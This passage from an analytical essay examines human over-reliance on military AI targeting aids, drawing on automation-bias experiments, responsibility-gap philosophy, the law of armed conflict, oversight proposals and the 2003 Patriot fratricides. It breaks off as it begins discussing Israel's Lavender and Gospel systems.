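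The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who wants analysts to use test records, but it also means that those records could mislead analysts. An analyst who hears that the truck model has passed extensive tests, but not that the tests took place in the desert, may trust it more in a wooded town.

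### Unreliable advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task in which people couldn't check the advice, whereas people in the aircraft experiments often could. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. Participants knew that the robot could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take it seriously.

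The 135 students reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. The 423 American adults who took part online reversed theirs in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Their decisions about the missile changed about as often. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

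Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants may not have been unreasonable. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, the symbols were gone, and the robot had supposedly been programmed to process such images. They could in theory have noticed that it disagreed too often. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree in

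0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

of the rounds, or about four in twelve. The random robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference in one session without ever learning the right answers. An analyst who never hears whether the truck was a launcher is in a similar position.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the robot was somewhat more likely to dissuade people from attacking than to persuade them to attack.

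### Experience, good records and time pressure

Bad advice can mislead experienced specialists even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

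| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not apply in a clinic, because the researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate.

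The ten correct suggestions worked like a good test record. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one model mislabels 10 vehicles in 100 and the analyst catches six of the mistakes, while a better model mislabels four and the analyst catches one. The better model still leaves fewer mistakes, three instead of four, but the analyst catches only one in four instead of six in ten. A commander who assumes that the analyst will still catch six in ten will be overconfident.

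Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants gave AI suggestions more weight when short of time, which probably made wrong suggestions more harmful. But time pressure hurt performance less with the AI than without it, so removing the AI would not necessarily help people in a hurry.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a study of undersea threat detection in which software pointed out possible targets. Participants used the cues fairly sensibly, and their detection with the cues didn't get worse when they were tired. However, when tired, they were more confident in their false alarms. This adds to the doubts about Wood and Rebera's rule, under which commanders rely on opaque systems when they are least able to exercise judgment.

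There is less evidence about language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, confident prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

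### Cadets with advisers and officers' stated trust

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After they chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again.

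The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment could measure whether advice swayed the cadets but not whether it led them into error. It also had no control group that reconsidered the question without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the robot was about as persuasive as the human, which suggests that part of what looks like deference to machines may be a willingness to take advice from a colleague.

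In another experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh an attack against the risk to civilians. Both an aggressive and a conservative AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either one. A person who is formally responsible for a strike can still feel less responsible for it, and may then check less carefully.

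The evidence on serving officers is mostly about what they say they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of them with decades of service. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision and autonomy and how many civilians died. Modern War Institute's account of what appears to be the same survey mentions nearly 100 responses and calls the respondents a convenience sample.

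Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. International regulation also increased trust. Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically.

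Lushenko's survey supports that conclusion about officers' stated attitudes, but it didn't give them any recommendations to accept or reject. In the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed bad advice. None of the survey's nine attributes concerned whether users could understand the technology, so it can't show how much officers care about explanations.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that operate without a human. The comment suggests a gap in understanding, because precision and accuracy are different measures. The truck model in the previous section had 98% accuracy but only 32% precision.

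### Rejecting good advice

Distrusting machines can also get people killed. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead and shot the plane down, killing everyone on board.

Experiments also show people relying too little on machine recommendations. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science assessed recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree with those they believed an AI had made. Their expertise in machine learning made no difference, but those who knew more about security agreed more often. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who had done well during practice were less likely to change their answers. That is sensible if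 they were good at the task, but it would lead to more errors if the aid was better.

Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of under-reliance: cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. However, the figures are hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times, and the analysis covers 516 trials. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. If those trials were included, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed, and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate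 of under-reliance could therefore be much lower. Kahn and colleagues also note that people may keep their answers for reasons other than distrust.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help an analyst find an AI system's mistake, or it can just make the analyst more likely to trust the system. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

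Giving an analyst a readable model doesn't guarantee that the analyst will catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting its outputs. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, since engineers and auditors may still find errors in them.

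In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the answer when checking seems too much trouble.

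This would explain why some explanations help and others don't. The periscope officer, for example, could check the heatmap at a glance. If an assistant writes a page about the truck's routes and timing, the analyst has to compare each claim with other intelligence, which may take longer than assessing the truck from scratch. The analyst is then more likely to accept the page because it sounds reasonable. Similarly, a review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that designs work best when they prompt users to verify the output independently.

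Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's answer, or show the answer only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance in a task about planning healthy meals. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design works. Forcing is not always enough, however. Holbrook's participants had to commit to an answer before they got the robot's opinion, and most still deferred to the robot, probably because they had nothing left to check. Maven's analysts may have less protection, since the yellow box is already on the image when they review it.

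None of these explanation experiments involved soldiers or targets, but they give the department a reason to test an explanation tool on its own analysts before assuming the tool makes them more careful.

### Who the relevant personnel are and what they need

The "relevant personnel" include both the analyst who confirms labels and the commander. The commander needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and how often analysts catch them. Without the second figure, the commander can't judge how reliable a label "confirmed by an analyst" is.

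The group should also include people who never look at a target. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who followed such a procedure would not be showing automation bias, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote it. The officer who sets the number of labels to review per hour determines how much time analysts have to check each one, and the screen's designer determines whether they see the truck before the label "launcher". These people also need to understand how users respond to the system.

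The experiments give only weak support for general training about AI. Practice at the job itself is probably more useful. Analysts should learn to identify vehicles without the model, so that they can compare their own judgment with its label. They should also learn which conditions its tests covered, and how many of its flags are likely to be wrong where launchers are rare.

Analysts then need to practice with the model on images of known vehicles, including some it labels wrongly, and get immediate feedback. The department could use the same exercise to decide who is ready to work with the model, and repeat it after each major update. It would have to score how analysts respond to correct labels as well as wrong ones, because an analyst who rejected every label would catch all the false alarms but also dismiss every launcher the model had correctly identified.

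## Who can be held responsible when the reasons are missing

Even a well-trained analyst will sometimes confirm a wrong label, and someone must answer for any strike that follows. Suppose a board of inquiry asks a commander why a missile hit a civilian truck. The commander can say that the model labelled the truck a launcher and the analyst agreed, but nobody at the inquiry can explain why the model produced that label.

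Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It may seem that the commander has not managed this, and that nobody else could either. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To answer for an attack, someone must be able to give the reasons for it.
2. If an AI output was decisive, those reasons include the reasons for the output.
3. Nobody can recover the reasons for an opaque system's output.
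4. So nobody can fully answer for an attack in which such an output was decisive.

### Whose reasons

Answering for an attack involves giving reasons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that when people are killed in war, their relatives have a right to know why, including who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked.

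But these are a person's reasons. The commander's reasons might be that the model had a good record on roads like this one, that the analyst had looked at the frame, and that a real launcher could have fired within minutes. The board can judge all of that without knowing how the tarpaulin affected the model's score. If a commander had acted on an informant's tip, the board would similarly ask why the commander believed the informant.

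The argument uses "reasons" in two senses. A commander's reasons are the considerations the commander acted on, whereas the reasons for the model's output are its causes. Someone who acts on an output doesn't automatically have to account for its causes, just as an artillery officer doesn't have to explain the optics of a rangefinder. But an engineer could explain the rangefinder and an interrogator could question the informant, while the board has little evidence about the model beyond the model's record.

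How much the missing reasons matter depends on what else the commander knew. If a second drone had filmed people raising a drilling rig that looked like a launch tube, the commander could defend the decision to fire without mentioning the model. The model's label would explain why anyone had looked at that truck, but it would not be a reason for firing.

If the commander had only the label to go on, the label decided the strike, but the board hardly needs to know why the system produced it. In the earlier example with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, only about one flag in three was right. A commander who knew this and fired anyway has fully explained the decision, and the explanation shows that the commander was at fault.

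Opacity causes more trouble when the commander has some independent evidence but not enough. Suppose a listening post picks up a radio signal from the truck, of a kind that is 20 times as likely to come from a launcher as from any other vehicle. The odds that the truck is a launcher start at 10 to 990. The model flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles, so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5, and the signal multiplies them by 20:

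(10 / 990) × 47.5 × 20 ≈ 9.6.

Odds of 9.6 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. The signal alone would give only 17%, so the flag is still decisive even though the commander had other good evidence. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If the model had learned to react to large aerials, a civilian truck with a powerful radio could set off both the model and the listening post, and the true probability would be well below 91%. Here the board does need to know something about why the model flagged the truck, so that it can tell whether the commander had two pieces of evidence or counted one piece twice.

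With good records, engineers could establish afterwards that the aerial raised the score, so the claim that nobody can recover the reasons for an output is also too strong. But they could not establish that nothing else raised it, and the commander could not have waited for their findings. The argument therefore supports only the fairly modest conclusion that perhaps nobody can fully explain why the label was wrong, even though someone can answer for relying on it.

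### The responsibility gap

Even if somebody can answer for the strike, perhaps nobody deserves blame for it. A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Matthias, who introduced the term, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Ordinarily, an operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not behave as described.

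A machine that keeps learning upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great expense to the company. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

Unlike the lift, the truck model has weights that stay fixed between updates, so the company can test the same version that the analyst uses. But Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what information it lacks. If the company never thought to test the model on covered trucks, it had no list of what the model had learned that would have shown they were missing.

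Matthias rejects the remedy of having a human expert check each output for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, because the program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist. The same difficulty arises when a model is valuable because it finds vehicles that human observers miss.

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets and who can't predict the choices of a system that learns. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who did not control the aircraft's choice. Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child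 soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear responsibility.

The truck model has no aims of its own, so it is closer to artillery. Sparrow accepts that when a shell lands off target, responsibility stays with the officer who decided to fire. But Sparrow also describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and leaves open whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong. The commander in the truck case is in almost the same position. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes the same concern about decision-support systems, where people and software share the work in ways that obscure who is responsible.

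### Blame for relying, and responsibility without blame

There may be no gap in responsibility, because somebody chose to rely on the machine. Schieman, writing about autonomous weapons, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers even if they were incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving.

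This works well for a commander who never asked how often the model was wrong, but not for a careful one. Suppose the model's flags were right 19 times in 20 under the tested conditions, the analyst compared the frame with older images, and the commander waited as long as was safe, but the truck still turned out to be civilian. Wood and Rebera say that responsibility may be redistributed but is "never eliminated". That seems true of the duty to explain what happened, but it is less plausible for blame, since nobody in this case did anything wrong.

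Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons whose victims typically have nobody to hold responsible. Even if this can be called an accident, whoever approved the model for that use could have predicted how many such errors to expect. If one strike in 20 is wrong, a thousand strikes will hit about 50 wrong targets. Those officials owe an explanation of why they thought that number acceptable, and the commander, who made one careful decision, can't give it for them.

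Champagne and Tonkens instead suggest, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the officer would have agreed to take responsibility. It would also give the officer a strong personal interest in the test results. However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, and the relatives would learn who had accepted responsibility but not why the machine picked their truck.

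A state can also pay for a harm when no individual deserves punishment. UN talks on weapons that use AI have reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for the AI it deploys in armed conflict (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) builds on this kind of responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and a "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state has to pay. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, under which the state pays for the injuries its weapon causes however careful everybody was, as owners of dangerous animals often must under domestic law. Crootof argues that victims could almost never prove that a particular designer or officer had been careless, and that states would use such weapons more sparingly if they had to pay for every mistake.

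Under strict liability, the driver's family would have to show that an American missile destroyed the truck, which requires event records, but nobody would have to show why the model misclassified the truck as a launcher. Similarly, after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, which contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account, but the settlement did not depend on which account is correct.

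However, a mistaken strike may not violate the law of war if the attacker took proper precautions, and then it wouldn't be a war tort in the 2016 sense. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), a later article with almost the same title, extends the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians, for which nobody is currently liable. Another obstacle is that the truck case involves decision support, so states would have to agree to cover more than autonomous weapons.

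Enforcement is also difficult. The United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a foreign state generally can't sue it there without its consent. It does make voluntary payments, including about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, but a sum that small is unlikely to change how a military chooses its targets.

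### Blame on the nearest operator

When nobody clearly deserves the blame for a system's failure, it may still fall on a person who had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in 1979. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recognised systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident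 would have been minor "except for human failures".

The analyst who confirmed the label on the truck is in a similar position. The log includes the analyst's name and shows a confirmation 0.8 seconds after the label appeared. It probably doesn't show that a supervisor had set a quota of labels per hour, and it can't show why the model was wrong. A reviewer who follows the records will tend to focus on the analyst, because the records cover the analyst's actions in the most detail. The analyst may have been careless, just as the operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps. But to judge how careless, the reviewer needs to know about the quota, the training and the design of the screen. Better logs of what users do could therefore make the blame less fair unless the department also keeps records of those conditions.

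### Meaningful human control

It would be better to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but the phrase is vague. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the truck is civilian, the commander has a reason not to attack it, so the system should behave differently than it would if the truck were a launcher. This has to hold across a range of possible situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in its test pictures by detecting snow in the background. It would have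 labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A model that recognises launchers by the trees beside them has the same fault, even if it has not yet made a mistake.

An opaque system can meet this condition, because tracking depends on how the system's outputs vary with the world, not on whether anyone can follow its computation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for machine learning that is right only most of the time, provided it is reliable enough for its purpose. But they also want it to be possible to show that the system is responsive. Engineers would have to test the system on launchers in the open and civilian trucks under trees, and knowing something about what the model reacts to would help them choose such tests.

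Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. A person can meet both conditions without knowing why the model gave a particular truck a score of 0.93.

But the same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the tracing condition. The draft of the department's traceability principle would have permitted this, because it called for only technical experts to understand the department's AI. The adopted wording can rule it out if the commander counts among the "relevant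 personnel" and the "appropriate" understanding includes the model's weaknesses.

That may be a lot to ask of commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators know it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that commanders develop "functional confidence" in a system and delegate to it within defined bounds. This is more realistic, though the commander still has to know where the bounds should be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers also have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A vendor that withheld its test results from the analyst's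 unit would breach that duty.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over the weapon and is plainly to blame.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to take feasible precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces these duties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and the department explains its interpretation of them in its Law of War Manual. The United States is also not a party to the Rome Statute,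 which created the International Criminal Court, and its soldiers mostly answer to American military law.

Under the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The United States recognises a duty to take feasible precautions, and a July 2023 revision of its manual told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The duty is to check the truck itself, so a second image or a call to someone who knows the road would count as verification, but an account of the network's weights would not. Reasoning traceability could still matter where it makes a further check feasible. If the analyst's screen offered a ten-second test that showed whether the label depended on the tarpaulin, skipping it would be hard to defend. Test results also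 matter because they indicate how much more checking a label needs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes the related point that uncertainty about how any weapon functions can significantly affect its permissible uses.

Lawyers judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The usual American precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought the Soviet army was close behind. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he had honestly believed the danger was real. The department's manual also requires commanders to decide in good faith, based on the information they have.

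In the truck example, that information includes what was on the screen and what the commander had read or heard about the model's record. A court would need event records and test results, but would not need to know why the model applied the label. The standard could weaken if every unit confirms labels in under a second, because a commander who accepts such a confirmation may then look ordinary. Common practice isn't necessarily reasonable, but courts and boards of inquiry tend to learn what is reasonable from other officers.

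A mistake is not normally a war crime. According to Crootof, international law requires the accused to have acted "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says that this is especially hard to show when a machine behaves unpredictably. A commander who sincerely took the truck for a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian. Recklessness is a more realistic charge where the law allows it. If the commander fired on a label with no explanation after reading a test report that two flags in three were wrong on such roads, the prosecution's case would rest mostly on that report and proof that the commander had read it. The prosecution would have little use for an explanation of the label, but the defence could use its absence to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error.

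Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime, because war involves so many careless deaths that every commander would be a criminal. American military law is already stricter. Crootof cites a 1979 decision in which a US military court saw a "special need" for the armed forces to punish killings caused by simple negligence. Applying that idea to targeting decisions in combat would extend it considerably.

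Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Justice in Conflict traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita by an American military commission. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), superiors are liable only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's criminal act. A machine can't commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent. The doctrine doesn't apply to the truck case either, because the analyst's honest mistake isn't a crime.

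Command responsibility could apply if analysts were recklessly confirming labels and the commander did nothing about it. The log of confirmations would then be the main evidence, and being able to trace the system's reasoning would hardly matter. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a system working at machine speed may give a commander no sign of trouble before the harm occurs. That is true of the first bad strike, but less true of later ones if somebody reviews the records in between. American courts-martial have sometimes required more than proof that a commander "should have known". When the army tried Captain Ernest Medina in 1971 over the My Lai massacre, the judge told the jury that it had to find actual knowledge.

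Finally, the Protocol requires states to review whether each new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. The United States has had its own review policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed, and department lawyers review weapons before the department acquires them, according to a note in Horvitz and colleagues. Reviewers have to know how a weapon will behave in its expected use, so they need test results from realistic conditions. They don't strictly need to know the weapon's reasoning, though it could help them decide where to forbid the weapon's use. Crootof points out that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether an individual can answer for violations that result from its use.

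A more practical problem is that the truck model may never reach a weapons reviewer, because it doesn't fire anything. If it is reviewed, the lawyers' opinion covers only the version they saw. If engineers retrain the model in June, it is, for legal purposes, no longer the one the lawyers approved in March.

### Congress, courts and the public

So far the people judging the strike have been able to see the file, but in the United States much of it would be secret. In *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) argues that secret national security agencies were already hard to oversee, and that adopting AI their own officials can't understand makes oversight harder.

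*The Double Black Box*, Deeks's Just Security summary of the book, describes how government secrecy and AI opacity make each other worse. Members of Congress already struggle to find out whether a secret operation was lawful, because they have few staff and limited expertise. Now they must also find out whether the use of a particular AI tool was lawful. Officials can already avoid defending a decision by classifying it, and if the decision relied on an opaque system, they may be unable to defend it fully even in private.

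The courts mostly defer to the executive on these matters. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory, which American missiles had destroyed in 1998 on suspicion that it was linked to chemical weapons. The owners said the government had been mistaken. The judges held that the courts could not review the decision to attack, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

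Deeks proposes that Congress pass a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require regular reports. A joint committee on AI with permanent staff would give members of Congress some expertise. Executive branch lawyers could question whether to use a model at all and what data to train it on. Deeks also looks to allies and technology companies, which know something about the tools and have leverage because the government needs their help. Companies seem an unreliable check on a system they are selling, although a language-model developer could at least refuse certain uses.

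Most of these proposals deal with secrecy, which officials can lift by giving more people access. Access alone does not make a neural network readable, but overseers can do a great deal without reading it. A committee could ask how many strikes relied on a label with no independent evidence, how many of those strikes turned out to be wrong, how often analysts caught the model's errors, and who decided that the error rate was acceptable. The department could answer these questions without explaining any individual output if it had kept the records and checked what it hit.

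The public may not hear the answers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can have all the evidence international law would require to attribute an attack and disclose none of it at home. In the truck case, the department could show the frame, the logs and the test report to a cleared committee and tell the driver's family nothing, even if the model were more explainable.

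## What could be traced after real strikes and accidents

Investigators of a real strike can use only the records that exist, whereas someone writing about a hypothetical strike can make up whatever records suit the argument. The public sees only part of what investigators find.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that the software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. People had written the classification rules, so these cases test whether readable logic is enough for accountability.

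In the Tornado's case, the rules made the error traceable. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in summary in 2004, found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft a coded request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because of a power failure on board. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This explanation showed engineers which criteria to narrow, and nobody could explain as clearly why the truck model scored 0.93.

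The Patriot crew did not have that account when they fired. MIT Technology Review describes how the computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station. An operator who sees an icon for an anti-radiation missile can't tell from it how loosely the software defines one. The system's logic was therefore opaque to the crew at the time, even though an engineer could have read it.

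Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot's software could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and the information never reached training or procedures. The culture around the system instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drills and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Process records therefore existed as test results, but the crews who most needed them never learned what they contained. The department's later principle could prevent this if its "relevant personnel" include crews.

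The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the Iraq war and identified three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

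The numbers resemble those for the truck model. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles. Two wrong engagements amount to only about one for every 20,500 friendly sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. The first figure is rough, since many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. None of the nine missiles caused any damage, so the Patriots also did what the department had sent them to do.

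Although the software was readable, the Defense Science Board lacked event traceability and found that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". An investigator who knows the software's rules can work out what it would do with a given radar track, but explaining a particular shot also requires knowing the actual track, the state of the communication links and what the crew saw.

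Neither public document names anyone who was held accountable for the deaths. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who did roughly what the Army had trained them to do, and traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. That is probably fairer than blaming the crews, but it spreads responsibility so widely that no person has much of it. The Army changed its software and training. The full reports remained classified, so outsiders couldn't judge whether any individual should have faced consequences.

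### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the article *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described two systems the army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel recommended buildings as targets. Lavender scored nearly every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 people.

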